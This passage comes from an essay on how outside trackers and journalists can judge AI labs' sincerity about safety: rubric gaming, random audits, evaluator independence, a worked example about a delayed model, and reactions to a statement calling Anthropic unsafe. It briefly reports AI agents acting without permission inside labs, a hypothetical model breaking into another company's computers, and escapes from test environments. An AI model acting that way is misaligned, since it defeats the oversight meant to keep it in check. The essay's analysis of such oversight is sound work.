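A lab can't write a policy to fit a rubric it has never seen. Similarly, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, quote legal scholars who think the process for choosing which tax returns to audit may have to stay partly secret, because cheats would otherwise game it.

But people try to guess secret rules, and their wrong guesses can make the evaluator's results less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the evaluator's error rate when people respond to their guess about a rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the evaluator would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

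For example, suppose that labs with an honest score of at least 50 deserve to pass, and that any lab can add up to 10 points by polishing its documents. A tracker that knows this sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, every lab between 50 and 59 raises its score to 60 and passes, and no lab below 50 can reach it. If the mark is secret and the labs guess 58, every lab between 50 and 59 fails, because those below 58 stop polishing at 58 and those on 58 and 59 do nothing, thinking they have already passed. If the labs guess 62 instead, those on 50 and 51 give up and fail because they think the mark is out of reach.

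The tracker can't easily correct for this, because hiding its rule also keeps it from knowing how labs will respond. Secrecy sometimes works better than publishing the rule, but it probably works badly for trackers. They publish grades and reasons for a handful of labs, and those labs can compare them with the previous year's to work out the rule. People in Germany organised a data donation project to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

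Cofone and Strandburg think that decision-makers exaggerate the danger of disclosure. They argue that revealing a criterion seriously increases gaming only if four things are true:

- The criterion is a loose enough stand-in for what the evaluator cares about.
- The people it judges can change how they do on it.
- Changing this costs them less than they gain.
- The change doesn't make them any more deserving.

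Having a whistleblowing policy on a website meets all four conditions, but having an outside investigator who resolves complaints within 60 days mostly fails the last, since a lab that arranges this has improved its treatment of employees. A tracker that feels it must hide a criterion should therefore consider whether the criterion is weak. Cofone and Strandburg write mainly about decisions such as loans and hiring, but their warning that secrecy can also shield the decision-maker applies to trackers, because nobody can tell whether a secret rubric favours the tracker's friends.

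#### Fairness to the lab

A bad grade can drive away a lab's customers and recruits, so the lab should be able to find out what it did wrong. Keeping the criteria secret also hurts some labs more than others. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the rule for approving loans could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who had less information to learn from. Similarly, a large lab that employs former regulators would probably guess a tracker's criteria better than a new lab with one policy officer.

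A tracker can publish its standards but show the gameable details of its scoring only to an outside auditor. It can also send each lab the evidence about that lab before publishing the result. The lab then gets a fixed period, perhaps a week, to correct factual errors and write a reply, but no power to delay or approve the result.

The tracker should also check its own mistakes for patterns. If later evidence overturns six of 20 failing grades for labs that release their models openly, but only one of 20 for other labs, the rubric probably penalises openness itself.

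### Publishing the standard and randomising the checks

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add new tests and keep the details secret. The legal limit was still public, so an honest carmaker knew what it had to achieve.

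Trackers can make their checks harder to game by choosing claims at random. Suppose a lab makes 30 checkable claims in a safety report and exaggerates six of them. If the lab knows which three a tracker will check, it can make sure those are true. If the tracker picks three at random, it has a 50% chance of finding at least one exaggeration, and if it picks six, a 77% chance. Exposure must also cost the lab enough. If exaggerating is worth $10 million to the lab and exposure would cost it $15 million, three checks give it an expected loss of $7.5 million, which is less than it gains and so won't deter it. Six checks raise the expected loss to $11.6 million, which might be enough.

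*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes random spot audits, a lottery to choose which claims to verify, and a public record of errors. Some system like this seems necessary, because in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, though the sample was small and only one person coded it.

#### When to reveal the draw

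A tracker that chooses at random must also decide when to tell labs what it has chosen. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, compare evaluators who draw a rule at random and reveal it before people respond with evaluators who draw one only after people have responded. They find that revealing the rule first is better.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a tracker might ask for any of ten kinds of record, such as a decision memo or a contract with an outside tester. A sincere lab has all ten on file but time to prepare only one for release. An insincere lab has one convincing fake. If the tracker picks a kind of record at random and then asks for it, the sincere lab always passes and the insincere lab passes 10% of the time. If labs have to submit one record before the tracker picks, both pass 10% of the time,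 and the tracker learns nothing.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, a developer trains an AI without knowing which tasks an evaluator will draw. The developer can't prepare for a particular test, so it does best by improving the AI on every task it thinks the evaluator might include. A fixed, published set of tasks gives the developer no reason to work on anything else.

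The two results differ because the developer's preparation in Truong and colleagues' model is real improvement, while in the records example the lab only has to produce evidence of what it has already done. A tracker can use both approaches. In January it can announce that it will examine security, whistleblowing or outside testing in December, without saying which, so that labs have a reason to improve all three. In December it can tell every lab exactly which records it wants and set a deadline a few days away.

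Drawing test tasks at random makes scores noisier, since a lab may get a lucky draw. The tests also become less informative as the developer sees more of the tasks. If an evaluator with a stock of 100 tasks draws 20 each time instead of five, the typical error from luck falls by more than half, but the developer sees the stock four times as fast. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep discovering new tasks, because reshuffling the old ones only delays the problem.

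### Signs closer to the conduct

Random checks are useful only if somebody can see the records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get little time, little information and limited access to the models they test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A lab can therefore truthfully announce an outside evaluation that was too shallow to find much. A tracker should give credit for the access a lab provided, including how many days the evaluator had and whether it could test the model without its safeguards.

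#### Audited spending

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up less than a year later, and people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI may have planned to provide most of the computing power in later years, or it may have gained credit for a promise that nobody could check.

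An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have found out how much the team received. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this kind of verification, in which outsiders use non-public information to confirm specific claims, such as how much computing power a lab used to train a model. Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but a lab can label commercial work as safety work. For example, teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work that also makes the chatbot easier to sell. An auditor needs a definition of safety spending that a lab can't stretch, and should report how much went to work with no obvious commercial use.

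#### Evaluators who can publish bad news

OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors give it the right to approve what they publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these contracts, whose terms are also confidential. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the result. It has approved several detailed reports, and it deserves some credit for publishing the terms. But readers can't know what an assessor would have written without those restrictions.

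METR obtained better terms for a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside labs start operating without permission. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, with no right to approve the final report. However, they could remove information about themselves and leave silently at any point before approving its release. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the study's design and some of its judgements, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant.

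Letting labs withdraw from a test unannounced is a serious weakness, because the labs with the most to hide have the most reason to leave. Readers who see four labs in the results can't tell whether a fifth started and withdrew. An evaluator could fix this by publishing the number of participants at the start, even without naming them.

The best evidence that an evaluator is free to criticise a lab is that it has done so. In May, after receiving non-public material from Anthropic, METR (2026) said publicly that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. The finding counts against Anthropic's analysis, but Anthropic gave METR the means to reach it, which an insincere lab would be less likely to do.

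Evaluators also need money. Tech Policy Press published a proposal that labs pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the first instalment. An evaluator paid by the fund wouldn't have to please any single lab but might still avoid offending the industry, so someone other than the labs should decide who gets the money.

Labs can also influence the standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations and is intended to inform emerging standards. OpenAI knows a great deal about testing models, so ignoring its advice would be foolish. But a company that helps set the standards will tend to recommend tests it can pass, even if it means well.

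### A ranked list of actions

In 2026 a critic of the AI labs posted online a list of actions the labs could take to show good conduct, ranked by how hard each would be to explain without assuming good faith. The critic also estimated the probability that at least one leading lab would take each action within a year.

| Action, from strongest evidence to weakest | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consistently support an American bill for a pause within three years, conditional on an international agreement | 1% |
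| Spend over 1% of training compute on drawing out models' full abilities, and keep a sixfold safety margin in outside tests | 5% |
| Give up the right to approve outside evaluators' publications | 10% |
| Multiply each lab's funding of the Frontier Model Forum by more than 100 | 30% |
| Publish an account of an incident before an outsider discovers it | 20% |
| Back a binding law against its commercial interests that it previously opposed | 40% |
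| Support the AI Kill Switch Act | 60% |

The critic proposed treating labs less adversarially as they take these steps, with more credit for stronger steps. This is more useful than a general demand for sincerity, because a lab can see which steps would earn credit and outsiders can see whether the lab has taken them.

The strength of the evidence, though, depends on how much more likely sincere labs are than insincere ones to take an action, which these probabilities don't measure. An action that 60% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere ones would take is stronger evidence of sincerity than one that 2% and 1% would take, even though it is far more common. Sincere labs are six times as likely as insincere ones to take the first action, but only twice as likely to take the second. The critic seems to recognise that rarity isn't all that matters, since they ranked the funding increase above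 the incident report despite giving the increase a higher probability.

Labs can see from the published list which actions will earn credit, and an insincere lab will start with the cheapest, which may well be supporting the AI Kill Switch Act. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order this for a system that could cause catastrophic harm. The power to give such orders could be very expensive for a lab, but endorsing the bill costs the lab money only to the extent that it makes the bill more likely to pass. If the law would cost a lab $1 billion and its endorsement raises the chance of passage from 5% to 6%, the endorsement has an expected cost of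 $10 million, which the lab might earn back through goodwill.

Giving up approval rights should hold up better as a test once it is published, because a lab that does it purely for credit still can't stop an evaluator from publishing bad news. But the test must specify which rights a lab has to give up. The four labs in METR's pilot already had no right to approve the final report, but they kept their right to remove information and leave silently. A lab could offer the same terms again and claim credit for the third item on the list.

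Another reason to publish the forecasts is that people tend to think, once a lab has acted, that it was always going to or that nobody could have expected it. A dated probability makes both mistakes harder. Publication also means that more people will notice if no leading lab supports even the bill that the critic thought most likely to win a lab's support.

An evaluator that publishes a list of sincerity tests should record the publication date and give full credit for anything a lab did before then. For later actions, it should consider what the lab gave up and what it gained. It should also replace tests as labs learn to pass them without giving up much.

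### A working procedure

Most of these remedies fit into a routine that a small tracker or a single journalist could follow.

| Practice | For a tracker | For a journalist | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive every version | Save policies and announcements automatically, and publish the changes | Save the page before calling the lab | Trivial edits can bury important ones |
| Demand a cost ledger | Give no points for a sacrifice until the lab itemises it | Ask what the lab could really have sold, and what it got instead | Labs will say that some figures are confidential |
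| Ask each lab the same unannounced question | Draw it from a public list and send it to every lab at once | Put the question to competitors too | A small press office may answer late |
| Score failures more heavily than passes on easy tests | Set the penalty before seeing the results | Give a broken promise as much space as the original promise got | Honest labs sometimes fail by accident |
| Rescore after a year | Put an expiry date on every grade | Put a follow-up date in the calendar | Old stories attract few readers |
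| Retire worn-out indicators | Stop giving points for what every lab does | Stop reporting it as news | Scores are harder to compare over time |

Asking every lab the same question lets evaluators compare the answers. If all five leading labs refuse to say who can cancel a safety delay, a journalist learns little about any one of them, but if four answer, the fifth needs to explain why it won't. For fairness, evaluators should publish the topics in advance, but not which question they will ask or when.

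In the earlier example, 95% of sincere labs and 60% of insincere labs pass a well-known test. For points to add up the way evidence does, a failure should subtract about 4.5 times as many points as a pass adds. If 15% of sincere labs fail for innocent reasons, rather than 5%, the ratio drops to about 2.8. A tracker should therefore find out why a lab failed before applying the full penalty.

Labs change, so the tracker needs to rescore them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving each audit finding a validity period, after which people should not rely on it unless someone has rechecked it. When the tracker rescores labs, it should also publish its own mistakes, including any cases where it praised a lab too early.

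Evaluators can stop awarding points for an indicator that every lab has passed for two years, but they should still deduct points from a lab that later fails it.

### From announcement to verdict

Suppose that on March 2 a lab called Tamarind announces a 90-day delay to its new model. It says that outside experts will use the time to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the delay will cost it $450 million in sales, or $5 million a day.

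A journalist saves the announcement. In her first report, she writes that Tamarind "says" it is delaying the model for safety reasons. She leaves out the word "sacrifice" because she doesn't yet know what the lab is giving up. She also reports that Tamarind hasn't explained who could end the delay early, and she marks its planned end date, May 31, in her calendar.

A tracker compares the announcement with its archived copy of Tamarind's safety framework. The framework already required 30 days of outside testing before any release, so only 60 of the 90 days announced are new.

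*The ledger.* The journalist asks Tamarind for an itemised estimate, and it declines. A supplier tells her that a new data centre will open on day 50, and that until then Tamarind could serve only half the expected demand. She and the tracker produce a rough estimate with help from two analysts.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales that Tamarind says it will lose | $450 million |
| Minus sales during the 30 days of testing it had already promised | $150 million |
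| Minus sales it had no computers to serve between days 31 and 50 | $50 million |
| Minus sales of older models on the same computers | $90 million |
| Minus sales that customers will only postpone | $60 million |
| Remaining cost, before any gain from publicity | $100 million |

This is less than a quarter of the figure Tamarind announced, but it is still a lot of money to give up for show. Nobody outside Tamarind can tell whether the publicity is worth more than that.

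The tracker draws a question from its public list and sends it to five labs on the same morning, asking for the contract terms that govern what outside testers may publish. Tamarind replies within two days with a clause that lets its testers publish without approval, after a week's notice. Two other labs send clauses that require approval, and two don't answer. Tamarind's reply is the best evidence so far in its favour, and the tracker gives it more points for the clause than for the response time.

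On day 55 a competitor releases a similar model. On day 62 Tamarind releases its own model early and says that testing has gone well. A week later the testers report that they had finished only two of their three planned studies.

Tamarind may have stopped waiting because the competitor's model had already made the same help available, so a longer delay would have protected few people. Or it may only ever have meant to wait until its data centre was ready. The tracker asks when Tamarind chose the new date, and the lab sends a launch schedule from day 40 that already gives day 62. The competitor's release can't explain a date Tamarind had chosen two weeks earlier. If Tamarind had planned on day 62 from the start, it expected the delay to cost about $30 million, not $100 million. But the schedule may have been a contingency plan, which most companies would have.

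The tracker sends Tamarind its findings and gives it a week to reply. Tamarind says that the third study duplicated the second, and the testers partly agree. The tracker publishes the reply and reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it, because Tamarind had promised 90 days and never announced a change of plan. The tracker publishes its conclusion that Tamarind waited 32 days longer than it had already promised, broke its public commitment, and allowed testers to expose this. It rates the delay as weak evidence against Tamarind's sincerity and the testers' contract as moderate evidence for it. The journalist reports the broken promise as prominently as she reported the announcement.

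A year later, the tracker reviews Tamarind's next model. The lab let the testers finish all their studies before releasing it, although it had not announced this and nobody was giving points for it. The tracker raises Tamarind's grade. By then four of the five labs have announced safety delays of their own, so the tracker also stops giving points for announcements and counts only the days a lab waits beyond what it had already promised.

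## How much suspicion is justified, and whether motive matters

The tracker in the Tamarind example spent a year collecting modest evidence about a single delay. A cynic would call this a waste of time, and might argue as follows:

1. Labs know which signs outsiders look for.
2. An insincere lab could produce those signs.
3. Any lab that produces them gains customers, recruits and political favour.
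4. Therefore the signs are no evidence of sincerity.

The first three statements are often true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. They make it likely that some insincere labs will pass a test, but a pass is worthless only if insincere labs pass at least as often as sincere ones. An insincere lab may find passing too expensive, make a poor attempt, or expect no serious consequences for failing. In the earlier example of a well-known test, 60% of insincere labs passed, and a pass still raised an outsider's confidence that a lab was sincere from 50% to 61%.

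If a lab passes five such weak tests and the results are independent, confidence that it is sincere rises to 91%. But the results may not be independent, because a good press office helps with many tests at once. Suppose that 60% of insincere labs have a good press office and pass every test, the other 40% fail every test, and sincere labs fail each test 5% of the time by accident. Five passes then raise confidence only to 56%, which is less than a single pass does, because sincere labs sometimes fail and insincere labs with a good press office never do. The cynic is therefore nearly right about a long run of passes that all depend on the same skill. A tracker learns more from tests that need different skills. For example, the lawyers who kept Anthropic's prospectus consistent could not decide what the Pentagon would do to the company.

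A cynic who starts with a very low opinion of a lab may reasonably still distrust it after it passes a good test, but should distrust it a little less.

### Suspicion that nothing could disprove

Some critics would judge a lab insincere whatever it did, so they aren't testing its sincerity. They say that a lab wants publicity if it gives something up, is hiding something if it says nothing, and never meant to keep a promise if it drops one. Each of these explanations is sometimes correct.

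Under probability theory, an outsider can't count both a sacrifice and the lack of one as evidence that a lab is insincere. The outsider's current confidence has to equal the average of the levels it might move to, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is 40% likely to be sincere and 50% likely to make a sacrifice. If seeing a sacrifice would lower that confidence to 30%, seeing none would have to raise it to 50%. So anyone who thought Anthropic less sincere for withholding Mythos Preview should have been prepared to think it more sincere if it had released the model to everybody in April. Anyone who wasn't could at most have treated the decision as no evidence either way.

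Reactions to Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 show how hard it can be to tell fair suspicion from automatic suspicion. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, thinks Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If Anthropic's promise was only a veneer, it's unclear what keeping it would have shown. But events could contradict another of her complaints, that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from today's AI. People have already used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data, and Anthropic could answer the complaint by reducing such harm.

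Another critic of the change took a harsh but testable view of Anthropic, promising to admit publicly to being wrong if the company ever pauses for a long period at serious cost.

Trust can become as automatic as suspicion. An admirer may see integrity when a lab keeps a promise and candour when it openly breaks one. An imaginative person can find a charitable reading of almost any event, so finding one is not much evidence that it is true.

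### The case for ignoring motive

If a lab's precautions stop someone from making a biological weapon, the people it would have killed are equally safe whether the lab acted from conviction or for publicity. Outsiders could therefore reward good conduct without trying to judge whether it is sincere.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan distinguish effort that improves what an evaluator cares about from effort that only games the evaluator's measurements. In their classroom example, a student can get a better grade by studying, cheating on the test or copying homework. The teacher sees only the test and the homework, but can choose how much each counts.

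A tracker might similarly grade a lab's security on an outside break-in test and on its documents. Suppose the lab has one unit of effort to spend:

| How the lab spends its effort | Break-in test | Documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving its security | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rehearsing for the test | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Polishing its documents | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

A lab that cares only about its score will rehearse for the test if the tracker counts only the test, and polish its documents if the tracker counts only those. If the tracker counts both equally, the lab will improve its security, because real security helps with both, so the tracker doesn't need information about the lab's motives.

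This doesn't always work. If improving security earned only 1 point on each measure, the lab could split its effort between rehearsing and polishing and get 1.5 on each. No choice of weights would then make real security the best option, and the tracker would have to find something else to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some scoring rule that never punishes better results can make people choose the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. So if no choice of weights works, a more complicated formula based on the same measurements won't work either.

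The political theorist Jon Elster gives another reason to tolerate insincerity. In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), he compares the convention that wrote the American constitution behind closed doors with the French assembly that debated its own in public. Speakers with an audience have to defend what they want by appealing to the common good, even if they care only about themselves. Elster calls this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A principle that matches the speaker's interests perfectly looks suspicious, so the speaker has to concede something. Once he has appealed to a principle, opponents can also hold him to it when it becomes inconvenient.

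Labs face similar pressure. A lab that tells legislators it favours regulation on principle will find it awkward to oppose every actual bill, and its employees can quote its public statements back to its managers. But the pressure depends on people noticing inconsistency, and on labs stating principles more definite than their conditional support for a pause.

Elster argues that publicity also has a drawback, because people find it harder to change their minds after taking a position in public. An AI lab might likewise keep a mistaken safety rule to avoid looking hypocritical, so outsiders who punish every change of policy may get consistency but worse judgement.

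### When motive still matters

Rewards give a lab a reason to be careful only when its conduct can earn them. Suppose a lab makes 100 decisions a year that affect safety, and outsiders see 30 of them. If the lab is careful mainly when watched, it might get all 30 right but only 20 of the other 70. Outsiders would see a perfect record, even though the lab got half its decisions wrong. Many of the decisions that matter most, such as how staff use a new model before its release, are ones outsiders rarely see.

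Motive also matters in situations nobody planned for. None of Anthropic's published rules required it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the decision depended on what its leaders cared about, whether that was protecting hospitals from hackers, avoiding lawsuits or getting publicity. Rules and rewards for AI will probably have many such gaps, because they are based on what people expected the technology to do.

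The incentive to keep a safeguard can also reverse. If a safeguard costs a lab $50 million a year and earns it $80 million in goodwill, a sincere lab and an insincere one will both keep it. If the goodwill falls to $20 million, perhaps because the government has started to treat caution as disloyalty, only a lab that values the safeguard itself at more than $30 million a year will keep it. The Pentagon dispute was partly such a case, because Anthropic's terms for military users cost it little until Hegseth made them expensive.

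Motive makes little difference when conduct is visible, specified in advance and easy to reward. If a lab hires a good auditor by the deadline and shows the auditor everything, outsiders don't need to know why it did so. But they do need to know much more about a lab's motives before they let it decide by itself when a powerful model is safe.

But a good motive doesn't guarantee good conduct. Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff sincerely feared AI and were racing to build it anyway. Leaders convinced that only they can be trusted with superintelligence may take risks that a purely commercial company would avoid. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, made this accusation in November, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

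### "Not a safe AI company"

Hendrycks was talking about Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, his organisation released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers rarely agree about AI, as Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They include safety researchers, AI ethicists, advocates of open-source AI, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signers within a week.

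Four months earlier, Anthropic had come first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement, as did Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project.

The signers mainly object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement (AI doing the work of building better AI), even though the company warns that this process could escape human control. They also accuse Anthropic of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes this as a disconnect between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. According to Constantin, the Center also says Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors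 as a core advantage.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also signed, gave his own reasons the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anybody who does so has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He also complains that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September interview whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic.

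#### How well the charges hold up

The charge about racing is hard to dispute, since Anthropic tells investors it will fall behind unless its AI helps build better AI. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It fits some smaller amendments better, such as the one that narrowed the ASL-3 security rules eight days before they took effect.

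The lobbying charge is the most contested. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft put proposals the company had made publicly for months into legal language for a few congressional offices already working on the subject. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the newest ideas, such as slowing development, weren't ready. Mowshowitz replies that the bill a company circulates shows what it is asking for, and that Anthropic asked for too little. Cimino's account makes secrecy a less likely motive, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection to the bill itself.

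Anthropic had faced similar accusations in September, after Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. The spokesperson also said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, but the signers say that Anthropic isn't safe.

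Some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and accelerationists may dislike Anthropic mostly because it supports regulation. These motives don't make the charges false, and a lab that wants publicity can still have useful safeguards.

#### An absolute standard or a penalty for openness

On one reading, the signers correctly applied an absolute standard. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with only a C+, and the best of the nine can still be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute also reported that OpenAI had moved ahead of the other companies in risk assessment, and that its reviewers were worried about companies, including Anthropic, that had once banned military uses and then sought defence work. Tegmark and Aguirre could publish this ranking and sign the statement without contradicting themselves. The signers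 say they singled out Anthropic because, although its rivals are racing too, only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead.

On the other reading, the statement punishes the lab that discloses most. Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from Anthropic, including its warnings about self-improvement, its prospectus and the successive versions of its policy. A lab that had made no warnings or promises couldn't have contradicted itself this way. xAI failed the same index, but the statement doesn't mention it.

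Anthropic may not disclose the most. City AM cites a *Financial Times* report that the UK AI Security Institute did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The lobbying charge also came more from a leak than from Anthropic's openness.

The first reading probably better describes what the signers meant, but the statement could have the effect described in the second whatever they meant. Another lab might conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. The statement also sets no conditions that Anthropic could meet to change the signers' minds, so it is less useful as an incentive than a list of specific demands.

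### What harsh judgement does to disclosure

Suppose a lab discovers that one of its models broke into another company's computers. If it publishes the incident, it will be criticized and lose 10 units of reputation. If it hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that somebody will find out, in which case it would lose 30. The expected loss from hiding is 6, so a lab that cares only about its reputation will hide the incident.

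Outsiders can change this in three ways. They can reduce the penalty for an incident that the lab reports itself to less than 6, raise the penalty for a hidden one to more than 50, or raise their chance of discovering a hidden one to more than a third. Only the first requires leniency, and it reduces the penalty without removing it. If labs faced no penalty for misconduct they admitted, they could do whatever they liked and then confess. Some critics of Anthropic's February change balanced credit and blame well. They thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to break its promise, but still blamed it for making a promise that others relied on.

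The penalty also has to depend on conduct. If outsiders call a lab unsafe whatever it does, it can expect the same penalty for good and bad behaviour, so it has no reputational reason to improve.

These figures may exaggerate how much labs fear criticism. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. This is weak evidence, because most buyers had probably decided before the statement came out. Researchers or legislators may also care about the statement more than investors do. Still, the sale gives little support to the idea that a harsh statement will scare a leading lab into silence.

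### The case for less leniency

The critic who ranked actions labs could take to show good conduct thinks outsiders are still much too gentle with them. People who work on AI safety often know the labs' employees socially and find them competent and well-meaning, so they ask for clarifications and give the companies the benefit of the doubt. The critic compares this to testing an AI model by noticing that it has a pleasant personality and hasn't caused much trouble yet.

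The critic also argues that closer scrutiny will push labs away from outright misconduct and towards tactics they can defend if caught, such as writing reports that admit weaknesses or signing statements too vague to conflict with anything they do. The critic speculates that each lab's leaders believe their own route to superintelligence is the safest. If so, they would think it irresponsible not to use every advantage, and their main restraint would be the fear that exposure would permanently turn the public against them. On this argument, a lab's sincere belief in its own approach is a reason to watch it more closely.

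The critic thinks that if Anthropic and OpenAI go a year without another escape from a test environment, they may present better computer security as progress in alignment. This comes close to being suspicious of the labs whether or not incidents occur. But the prediction is specific enough to check, and the critic has listed actions that would justify a softer attitude.

The critic concedes that public pressure can make companies less transparent, especially if it falls mostly on the more transparent ones. The proposed remedy is for ratings to penalise labs that publish no framework or don't disclose incidents. This would put more of the pressure on those labs, and ratings could still be more lenient towards labs that report their own failures.

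The strongest part of the critic's case is that the stakes are high. High stakes mean outsiders should be more confident in a lab's sincerity before they rely on its word, but they don't make any particular lab more likely to be insincere. If wrongly trusting a lab would do ten times as much harm as wrongly distrusting it, a regulator should rely on the lab's word only when it is more than 91% confident that the lab is sincere. A regulator that is 80% confident should still insist on an inspection, and can do so without accusing anyone of lying.
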